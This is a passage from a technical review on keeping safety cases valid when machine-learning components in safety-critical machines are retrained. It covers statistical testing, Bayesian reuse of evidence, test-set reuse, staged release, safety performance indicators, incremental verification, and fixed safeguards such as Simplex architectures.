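| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |

The counts correspond to the stricter end of each SIL band, while the 300 million hours that Braband and Schäbe cite for SIL 4 correspond to the looser end. For road vehicles, Strigini (2021) quotes a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they match the fatality rate of average US drivers. At 25 miles an hour, that would take 12.5 years of non-stop driving.

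Daniels and Tudor think that such calculations make software look more reliable than it is, because the chance of failure is seldom the same on every run. A program with a 16-bit counter can work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February could have run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then failed the next day. The counter problem matters less for a network that processes each camera image separately, but the leap-day problem still matters a great deal. If such a network is tested from March to October, the tests won't include winter gloves, however many demands it handles.

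### Why a new version starts from zero

The count is evidence about the p of one network. Retraining produces a network with a different p, so the old successes are not samples of its behaviour. Daniels and Tudor list as a limit of the method that engineers must restart the count after any change unless they can justify why the earlier data are still valid.

The same reasoning restricts "proven in use" claims, which rely on a component's record in service. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), IEC 61508 accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. With quarterly retraining, about 13,700 blade machines would have to run day and night to collect 30 million hours on one version.

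Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to call this rule "too Draconian". In their view, small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant. One way to estimate this would be to fit a trend to the failure rates of successive versions, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that reliability may not improve steadily from version to version, so a trend cannot replace road testing each one.

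### Using the old version's record as a prior

A Bayesian assessment starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with test results. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that using what the manufacturer learned about the old network as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. If the old version might have been very bad, the new one might be only moderately bad. A few tests expose a very bad network, but a moderately bad one can pass many of them, so doubt about the new network should take longer to clear than the old prior implies.

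They propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old version fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse. The method assumes that both versions do the same job in the same environment, that demands are independent, and that the tests represent real use. The table gives the worst-case expected probability of failure for the new version.

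| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No new tests | 10 failure-free tests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |

Before any testing, a 10 percent doubt about the new version makes the figure ten times worse, because the worst case is a new version that fails every time. Ten tests nearly rule out that case, but no amount of testing brings the figure below 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that the old version was better than that.

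Getting below this floor requires stronger beliefs about the old version. One option is a probability that it has no faults, which is hard to defend for a neural network. Another is a full distribution for its failure probability. With that distribution and certainty that the new version is no worse, 100,000 failure-free tests support an expected failure probability of 2.63 × 10⁻⁵. The conventional calculation, at 99 percent confidence, needs about 175,000 tests to support the same figure. If confidence that the new version is no worse falls to 90 percent, 100,000 tests support only 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, for which the conventional calculation needs about 40,000. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a confidence limit, but a 10 percent doubt is enough to make this method need more tests than the conventional calculation.

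### How much credit is left

More experience with the old version can also weaken the case for the new one. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must be shown, with 95 percent confidence, to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile. If the assessor already has 90 percent confidence that the car meets a much stricter goal of 10⁻¹⁰, about 75 million fatality-free miles are enough without evidence from an earlier version. When they add an earlier version's record, along with 95 percent confidence that the new version is no worse, the benefit peaks at roughly 500 million miles driven by the old version and then declines. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the new version is bad in exactly those cases where the old one was excellent, and each additional mile the old version drove makes it more likely that it was excellent.

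Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption. The new version must be no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure probability is. If the old version has an unlimited failure-free record, the confidence that the new one meets its requirement r after n failure-free tests is at least

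φ(1 − g)ⁿ / [φ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

where g is a stricter goal that the developers probably met. With no new tests, this equals φ. So even an infinite record is worth no more than the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm. Taking r = 0.001 and g = 0.0001, the formula gives the following:

| φ | New failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
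| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

Starting from nothing takes 2,995 demands in the conventional calculation, so at φ = 50 percent the old record saves no testing.

How much test evidence survives therefore depends on φ, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified it. The best argument for a high value is structural. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also stop the blade, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one failed too. Retraining gives no such guarantee, because it produces negative flips, which are inputs the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cautions that repeated repairs to a machine learning system may just move its failure probability up and down.

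A manufacturer could instead estimate φ from its own history. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, it would need 59 comparable retrains in a row without a harmful one to support a φ of 95 percent with 95 percent confidence. It would also have to determine whether each of those retrains was harmful, which using φ was meant to avoid.

The latest work in this line finds a smaller reduction in new testing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before a change can replace about 120 new ones. In that example, only the season changes and the car's software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to future work and reports that practitioners usually either reuse old evidence in full or discard it.

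### How a reused test set wears out

A test set loses value with use, so reusing the old test images is only a partial remedy when the old results do not carry over. Suppose developers train 32 networks that are all truly 95 percent accurate, test them on the same 1,000 images, and keep the best. If their results vary independently, the winner will score about 96.4 percent on average, by luck. Feedback weakens the test further, because developers who know which changes passed will make more changes like them, including ones that suit only these images. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) therefore advises using a final test set once or hiding it completely from the developers.

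*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much larger a test set must be to stay reliable when it is reused. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in a measured accuracy, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, shows that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²) for n test images. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the first row below. The figures use ε = 0.01 (one percentage point), δ = 0.05 and k = 32 models.

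| How developers use the test set | Images needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) | 18,445 |
| k models fixed in advance | ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²) | 35,774 |
| Each pass or fail guides the next model | (ln(2/δ) + k ln 2) / (2ε²) | 129,348 |

With k models fixed in advance, the permitted risk must be divided by k, because any of them could get a misleading score. With feedback, it must be divided among the 2ᵏ possible sequences of passes and fails, because each could lead the developers to a different model. Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version of the formula, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), so their figures are slightly lower for the same settings.

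Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer images, in which developers learn the results but stop using the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, every result is a fail, so there are only k possible histories and 35,774 images are enough. This suits safety releases fairly well, but every approved version uses up a test set. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, assuming an engineer labels an image every two seconds. Safety-related images take longer if two people label each one independently, as in the lane-marking example in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

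Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point is also far too coarse for a network that may fail only once in 1,000 demands. But the same reasoning about reuse applies to the number of failure-free demands required, which rises from 3,000 for one network to about 6,500 for 32 networks fixed in advance, and to about 25,000 if each result guides the next network.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

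Developers can compare the old and new networks more precisely by running both on the same images, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference in accuracy. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the new network got 120 images wrong that the old one had got right, and 180 right that the old one had got wrong, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points. Measured on the same images, the 95 percent interval for that improvement runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. With a separate set of 10,000 images for each network, it would run from almost 0 to 1.2 points.

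Renggli and colleagues reduce labelling when the old and new versions of a model agree on most inputs. If the two versions disagree on at most 10 percent of inputs, comparing 32 models fixed in advance takes 29,000 images, at an error of one percentage point and a reliability of 99.99 percent. Without the limit on disagreement, it would take about 267,000. People have to label only the images on which the versions disagree, about 2,200 for a single new model.

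The rate of negative flips is the useful measure for safety, not the difference in accuracy. The new network's failure probability cannot exceed the old one's plus the negative flip rate, since every failure of the new network is either a demand the old network also failed or a negative flip. An old result can therefore be carried forward, but the flip rate needs its own bound. Showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 paired demands without a negative flip, as many as testing the new network from scratch. This approach still saves labelling, because people only have to examine the demands on which the networks disagree.

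### Replay and simulation

Paired tests are quick when the manufacturer has recordings. Suppose the machines stored the camera images from 3,000 demands that the old network handled correctly. Engineers can run the new network on all of them in an afternoon. If the new network would have stopped the blade in time on every one, it has 3,000 failure-free demands of its own, which restores the count that retraining reset.

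Replaying field recordings through the retrained network works only under demanding conditions. The developers must not have used those recordings to train or select the network, although they have a strong reason to, because field data is the best training data they have. The recordings must also still represent current use. If the manufacturer retrained because operators had started wearing thicker gloves, the old recordings will show mostly thin ones. A replay also cannot include rare situations that no machine has recorded.

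Replay is less informative for a car, because its decisions change what it sees next. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen. Li and colleagues found that driving planners that closely matched recorded paths did not always drive well in simulation.

A simulator can respond to the new version's decisions and produce thousands of situations that are rare on the road. But failure-free simulated tests are evidence only about the situations the simulator reproduces. If one real demand in 500 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a glove with a reflective strip, the real failure probability could be as high as 0.002 no matter how many simulated tests the new version passes.

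Developers can also make a test harder than real use. Salako and colleagues show that the resulting bound holds in service if the test includes more of the demand types on which the system fails most often, and each type looks the same as it does in the field. For example, hands in dark gloves might make up 30 percent of test demands and 3 percent of real ones. After a retrain, developers need to check that the list of difficult types is still right. If the list came from the old network's failures, the new network may have trouble with a type that appears less often in the test than in real use.

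### Staged release

Many manufacturers release an update to a few units before the rest. This provides evidence from real conditions, but mainly about large regressions. A first stage of 1,000 demands will almost certainly expose a network that fails once in 100 demands. The chance is 63 percent for a network that fails once in 1,000, and less than 10 percent for one that fails once in 10,000. For a continuous function, if an update raised the rate of dangerous failures from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing even one dangerous failure among 100 machines running for a month.

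Bishop and colleagues estimate how much longer a fleet can run after a period without accidents and still have, say, a 95 percent chance of having none. The answer depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If this is 92 percent, a fleet of constant size can run for another five times as long as it already has, so two months without accidents would justify ten more. At 82 percent they would justify two more months, and at 50 percent only 12 days. If the fleet starts small and grows at a steady rate, the factor of five falls to 1.45 in calendar time, because more vehicles use up the permitted operating time faster.

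Such high prior confidence is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for the complex, learned control functions of a car on public roads. They suggest replacing "no faults" with a very low failure probability, which supports claims over shorter periods. For frequently updated cars, the calculation holds only between upgrades, unless the developers can show that each change did not reduce safety, which again depends on φ. A single accident also removes the confidence entirely.

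Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers may be unable to settle the question before release. They would allow deployment when expected safety is acceptable, provided that field feedback quickly reduces the remaining uncertainty. This approach tolerates a risk without showing that dangerous failures are rare. It also depends on keeping each version in use long enough to learn from it. If 1,000 machines run continuously and each has one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet has one about every six weeks, so a manufacturer that retrains monthly would often replace a bad version before it had failed once.

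The manufacturer can avoid exposing operators to the new network during this period by installing it alongside the old one and letting only the old one control the brake. Every demand then gives a paired result under current conditions, with this winter's gloves and the current camera. These demands count toward the new network's 3,000, as replayed demands do. They do not show how operators will react to the new network, such as whether extra needless stops will lead them to cover the camera.

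## Building an assurance argument that can absorb a retrain

Engineers can work out by hand which claims lose their support after a retrain, as in the traffic-sign example, but they are more likely to miss a dependency in a larger safety case. Several research groups have tried recording the dependencies in the argument itself so that software can help find the affected claims.

### Tracing a change through the tree

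Engineers often draw an assurance argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. To trace a change, they mark the altered item, find the evidence about it, and follow the branches toward the root, marking every claim that depends on that evidence. Then they review the reasoning at each marked claim.

In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate propose giving each piece of evidence a version number and a manifest of the items that went into it and their versions. If the manifest lists version 3 of an item and the current version is 4, the evidence is out of date. Claims also carry the version numbers of the items they mention.

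Their example is a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles, where running out of fuel is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. An engineer simplifies the software by merging the task that estimates the fuel level into the task that warns the driver, and updates the part of the argument that describes these tasks. But an earlier analysis, which showed that the tasks could not get stuck in a loop, covered the old set of tasks. The manifest for that analysis lists the old architecture, so software can flag that the analysis needs to be repeated even if the engineer forgot about it.

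For the blade machine with the camera, the manifests might look like this:

| Evidence | Manifest | After network 3 becomes network 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-detection tests | Network 3, test images 2, camera 1 | Out of date |
| Audit of the image labels | Test images 2, labelling guide 1 | Current |
| Brake stopping times | Brake 1, motor 1 | Current |
| Estimate of overall risk | Hand-detection tests 3, stopping times 1 | Out of date |

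The risk estimate does not list the network, so software can trace the connection between them only through the manifest of the hand-detection tests. People still have to review the reasoning. For example, if network 4 responds 50 milliseconds later than network 3, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels another 10 cm before the brake engages. The stopping times are still correct, but together with detection at 40 cm they may no longer show that the blade stops in time.

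Jaradat and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the method. It is also coarse when applied to retraining, because every result about the old network goes out of date at once and the method doesn't indicate which ones the retrain has probably changed.

### Evidence that software can evaluate

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) write each piece of evidence as a measurable metric or a logical formula, so that software can check whether it is still true. They also attach descriptive tags and store everything in a database. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera network to trigger emergency braking and may move between factories with different corridors and speeds.

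One claim in its safety case is that a false detection, which makes the vehicle stop for nothing, wastes time but is not dangerous. The danger would be a collision from behind. Slightly simplified, the supporting formula is

if d(t) ≥ B and the network detects a non-existent object at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

where d is the gap to the vehicle behind, B is that vehicle's maximum braking distance, and T is the longest time the front vehicle needs to stop. The tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive".

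Suppose the vehicles behind travel at 2 metres per second, brake at 1 metre per second squared, and keep a gap of 3 metres. They need 2 metres to stop, so they meet the condition that they can stop within the gap. A new factory allows speeds of 3 metres per second, which raises the braking distance to 4.5 metres. A query for "braking distance" finds the formula, and the software reports that a 3-metre gap no longer meets the condition.

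Retraining the network does not affect this formula, which covers false detections by any network. The evidence about missed people depends on a measured rate and a limit, and retraining can change the rate. A testing tool therefore has to run the new network and write the new rate to the database. If the rate exceeds the limit, the display marks that evidence in red. This approach separates evidence that the retrain has made false from evidence that only mentions the network, which a comparison of version numbers does not do.

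What engineers do next depends on the result:

- If all the evidence is still valid, they update the stored values and close the task.
- If some of it has failed, they collect more data or improve the component until it passes.
- If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure it. This happens, for example, when a network that labels every pixel replaces one that draws boxes around objects, because the two make different kinds of errors.

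Cheng and colleagues caution that the argument may have gaps, so engineers may need to repeat some tests even in the first case. Engineers cannot know whether a retrain falls under the first case until they have tested the new network. The researchers built a prototype but did not measure whether it helps engineers find more invalid evidence.

### Limiting what a new model can affect

Another approach is to design the argument so that retraining changes only a few numbers in it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this for the perception component of an automated car. They divide the crashes that perception errors could cause into types of hazardous situation, and calculate an upper limit on their total probability:

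P(crash) ≤ R + Σ (E × M × C)

For each type of situation, E is how often it occurs, M is the probability of a dangerous sequence of perception errors in it, and C is the probability that such a sequence leads to a crash. R covers hazardous errors outside the listed types. M is calculated from single-frame error rates, which are measured separately for conditions such as crowded scenes. A new network directly changes only these rates, and engineers can measure them again on the same test sets and recalculate everything that depends on them.

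In the worked example, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Its lidar-based detector processes ten frames a second, and in simulations a crash occurs only if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 of 55 frames. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limits on these rates are 6.7 and 11.0 percent. If the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in 55 frames is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones.

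The last column below applies the same formulas to a hypothetical retrained detector that misses three more cars in the crowded frames and is otherwise unchanged.

| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses in 67 crowded frames | 3 | 6 |
| Upper limit on the crowded miss rate | 11.0% | 18.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 crowded frames | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Upper limit on crash probability, per frame | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

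The miss rate across all test frames rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the limit on crash probability becomes 45 times higher. An argument with this structure would reveal a regression that barely shows up in average accuracy.

The original figure is too high for a real car. At ten frames a second, it allows a crash about every 126 hours, although the calculation makes pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped car at every intersection. Almost 90% of the figure comes from crowded scenes, which had few test frames.

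The assumption that misses are independent is a more serious problem for retraining. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual-looking car in every frame. If this happened with one stopped car in a thousand, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be about ten times the calculated limit. Retraining can change which cars are hard to detect, so engineers also need to check the list of difficult conditions and the formula that combines the frames.

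AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case alongside a learned component, offers less help with updates. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) finds that AMLAS supports monitoring after deployment but concentrates on development and does not fully address learning or adaptation in operation. AMLAS also relies largely on manual work, which a team would have to repeat after each retrain.

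### Monitoring the argument in service

These methods start when someone requests a change, but an argument can also become invalid when nobody has changed the system. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep up to date with evidence from operation. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that runtime monitors check whether the system still meets its requirements, and engineers intervene when the data undermine the argument.

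UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is linked to a claim in the safety case and compares a measured value with a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false even if no SPI detects it.

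Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The blade machine's manufacturer could install a light barrier 40 cm from the blade and count how often a hand crosses it before the network detects the hand. The count would be a leading indicator for the claim that the network detects hands at 40 cm. The threshold might be one late detection per 1,000 crossings, and exceeding it would trigger a review of that network version. An operator touching the moving blade would be a lagging indicator, with a threshold of one event.

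The manufacturer has considerable freedom in setting these thresholds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 lets the creator of the safety case define "safe". In the scheme Ratiu and colleagues describe, the operations, safety and development teams have defined responsibilities for analysing each violation and finding its cause. They may respond by lowering the vehicles' speed, restricting where they drive, changing the software or training data, or grounding the fleet. How quickly they must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has increased.

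Two of UL 4600's rules are particularly useful after a retrain. Engineers must consider whether the update requires new or changed safety performance indicators (SPIs), and they must link SPI data to the version that produced it. Without that link, good results from network 3 could mask poor early results from network 4.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects safety measurements to the system's safety architecture, using an aviation example, so that engineers can revise the risk assessment as data arrive. It defines when the measurements and the safety case are consistent.

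Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the confidence in a safety claim as SPI results arrive. They use a simulated car with a network that detects traffic cones. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the claim about its performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty for possible flaws in the test data. During operation, confidence rises gradually over periods without violations, while a violation immediately shifts some belief to disbelief.

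The simulator records the position of every cone, so it can count the ones the network misses. A car on a real road needs another source for this information, just as the blade machine uses its light barrier. Engineers would also have to reset the calculation after a retrain, because otherwise confidence based on the old network's results would carry over to the new one.

A newer proposal, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, defines compliance as the distance between a robot's current state and a region of states that an assessor has certified. Nobody can measure this distance directly, so operators would track substitutes such as output statistics and task performance. The system would also need recertification or a revised operating domain if its surroundings drifted too far, even if the robot itself had not changed. Any confirmed failure that led to recertification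 would become a mandatory test. This last rule would be useful for any retrained model, but the framework has not been tested in trials, and the pilot result in one of its examples is hypothetical.

### Reusing a proof after fine-tuning

Test results apply only to the network tested, but part of a mathematical proof can sometimes carry over to a retrained network. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined region. For example, it can prove that a network gives the same answer for an image however the brightness of each pixel varies within a small range. These proofs can take a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid starting again after small changes to the weights.

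Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, save the range of values that the original proof allowed at each layer. After fine-tuning, they check that each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range, and that the last layer gives only safe outputs. If every layer passes, the safety property holds for the new network. These checks are much simpler than proving the whole network again, and they can run in parallel.

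Consider a network with one neuron in each of two layers. For an input x between 0 and 1, the first layer calculates h = 2x and the second calculates y = 3h + 1. The safety property is that y never exceeds 10. Suppose the saved proof allows h to range from 0 to 2.5, and fine-tuning changes the layers to h = 2.3x and y = 3.4h + 1. The new h never exceeds 2.3, so it stays within the saved range. Over that range, the new second layer gives a y of at most 9.5, so the property still holds.

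If fine-tuning had changed the first layer to h = 2.6x instead, h could leave the saved range and the check would fail, even though y would still never exceed 9.84. After a failed check, engineers therefore need to update the proof or make a new one, but the network may still be safe.

Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a lane using a camera. In the best case, checking the modified problem took 0.16 percent of the time needed to check the original. The method is meant for small adjustments, and a network retrained from random weights would be unlikely to fit the saved ranges.

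Engineers can also prepare for updates by verifying a network for a range of values of each weight, as in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021). The result remains valid as long as all the new weights stay within their ranges. These ranges are the closest equivalent to the permitted ranges for calibration data in ISO 26262, although they cover only the property in the proof. Wider ranges allow larger updates but make the calculation less precise, and if they are too wide, it can no longer prove the property.

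*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the strategy of an old proof instead of its results. The paper's tool, IVAN, records how the verifier split a difficult problem into easier cases, removes the splits that did not help, and starts from the rest when it verifies the new network. It still checks the cases with the new weights, so reuse cannot make it accept a false property.

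IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying the updated network from scratch for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times faster for networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The updates tested only rounded the weights to fewer digits, which changes a network less than many retrains do.

Ugare and colleagues also randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers. With 2 percent changes, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than a new proof. With 10 percent changes, it was slower for four of the five. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same limit for another type of verifier, where large modifications leave few old results to reuse.

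Reusing part of a proof does not always save time, even when the network stays the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examined verifiers that reuse part of one proof for other questions about the same network. The benefit varied widely, and reuse sometimes slowed verification. Their tool, which skips reuse when it is unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times faster than the existing method.

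The networks in these experiments are small. IVAN's had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, and those in the study by Das and colleagues had seven layers of 200 neurons each. The aircraft networks have roughly 13,000 weights, compared with about 12 million in the small image classifier ResNet-18.

A proof can also cover only properties that engineers can define mathematically. They can define small changes in brightness this way, but nobody has a formula for every image that contains a hand in a dark glove. A proof can therefore support the claim that the blade machine's network tolerates slight camera noise, but the claim that it detects hands still depends mainly on testing.

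### Unlisted hazards and weak arguments

Tracing finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded. Suppose the retrained network stops recognising hands in gloves with reflective strips. If the safety case and its tests never mention reflective strips, a search finds nothing to update, and the network can still pass every test for the claim that it detects hands.

Salay and colleagues address this problem with R, the part of their formula for situations outside the listed types. They suggest taking the hazard list from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing R on the other 0.6 percent. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, but a network can miss an object that any human driver would see.

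Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend periodic reviews of incident reports and hazard logs to find unexpected changes. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs. One detects accidents that lower-level indicators gave no warning of. This would reveal the missing hazard, but only after the accident. Another detects violations of higher-level claims without a lower-level warning, which may expose the gap sooner. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tested whether meta-SPIs work.

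Automatic updates can also make a weak argument look current. If the factory vehicle's formula for braking distance leaves out the following driver's reaction time, the software may report after every retrain that the formula still holds. In Herd and colleagues' method, a monitor that misses violations would steadily raise confidence in a false claim.

The usual reply is to include possible objections, called defeaters, in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues list them next to the claims they threaten, and engineers must answer them with further claims and evidence. Ratiu and colleagues do the same for the argument that SPIs keep the safety case valid. This helps only if reviewers think of the right objections and revisit them after a retrain. A manufacturer could also let software automatically withdraw support from a claim but require a person to restore it, although this would be a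 lot of work if the model is retrained often.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that changes in a learned component may be hard to trace to requirements, and suggest compensating with more testing, including regression tests. For changes too frequent for the normal process, they suggest setting acceptable ranges for the parameters and placing the network inside an architecture that continually monitors its performance.

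## Fixed safeguards around a model that changes

A manufacturer can avoid some of the retesting if a separate, simple part, certified in the conventional way, keeps the machine safe whatever the learned component does. Engineers can then retrain the learned component without revisiting most of the safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of this design as constraining the learned controller's authority, not making the controller fully verifiable.

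Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes a backup that takes over when something goes wrong, a supervisor that keeps outputs within limits, and a voter that combines the outputs of several models. Voting helps least with retraining because all of those models are learned components.

### A backup controller and a switch

The best-known backup design, the Simplex architecture, came from engineers who wanted to change software in running factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improvement that had worked on a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down. The paper also describes an "upgrade paradox" in systems where several computers vote. If engineers upgrade one computer out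 of three, the other two outvote it. If they upgrade two, those two control the plant, even if the new version has a bug. Three voting copies of a neural network would have the same problem after retraining.

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before that state becomes unsafe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case.

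In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast, unproved one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A checker then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers can replace that program as often as they like.

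A monitor usually cannot determine whether a controller's command is correct, but it can check whether the backup controller could still recover from the resulting state. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal control software is new and complex, while the secondary controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

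Some later versions relax the requirements on the backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace verifying it in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method uses no internal information about either controller, so the proof would presumably still hold if engineers retrained both without changing the checks.

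*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that, after switching to the backup, retrains the neural controller during operation and then returns control to the neural controller. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control for good. A manufacturer following TR 5469 would have to do the retraining offline.

The backup can also be a simple shutdown, as when the blade machine cuts power to its motor. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

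### Limits on the output

A limiter leaves the learned component in control but restricts what it can do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which switches all at once, with filters that adjust the output gradually.

For a machine with inertia, the limit must depend on its current state. Suppose a driverless cart brakes at 1 metre per second squared and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. It needs 5.1 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, but only 0.7 metres from 1 metre per second. A limiter that always braked 4 metres from an obstacle would act too late at the higher speed and far too early at the lower one, so engineers calculate the distance from the speed. Retraining the network that drives the cart does not affect this calculation, which depends only on the speed and the brakes.

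Tight limits can remove the reason for using a learned component. TR 5469 warns that a component under simple limits may end up mimicking the limiter. If the limiter held the cart to 1 metre per second everywhere, a network that had learned to drive safely at 3 metres per second in empty aisles would make the cart no faster. Wider limits preserve more of the benefit, but the brakes then have to handle more situations.

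### Physical separation

Engineers can also keep the learned component out of the safety-related system, with separate sensors, processors and power supplies for the safety function. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces IEC guidance on when IEC 61508 allows this. Engineers must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system and keep it independent of every safety-related system. They must also assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, and demonstrate that the actual rate is no higher than the one they assumed.

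A learned component at usage level C or D in TR 5469 needs no safety integrity level (SIL), but retraining can still invalidate the evidence for its failure rate.

### How a retrain changes the demand rate

Suppose a learned controller regulates the pressure in a chemical reactor, and a separate certified trip shuts off the feed if the pressure gets too high. The controller lets the pressure reach the trip point 0.5 times a year, and the trip fails on 0.005 of those demands. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand to get the rate of hazardous events. Here that is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or one event in 400 years.

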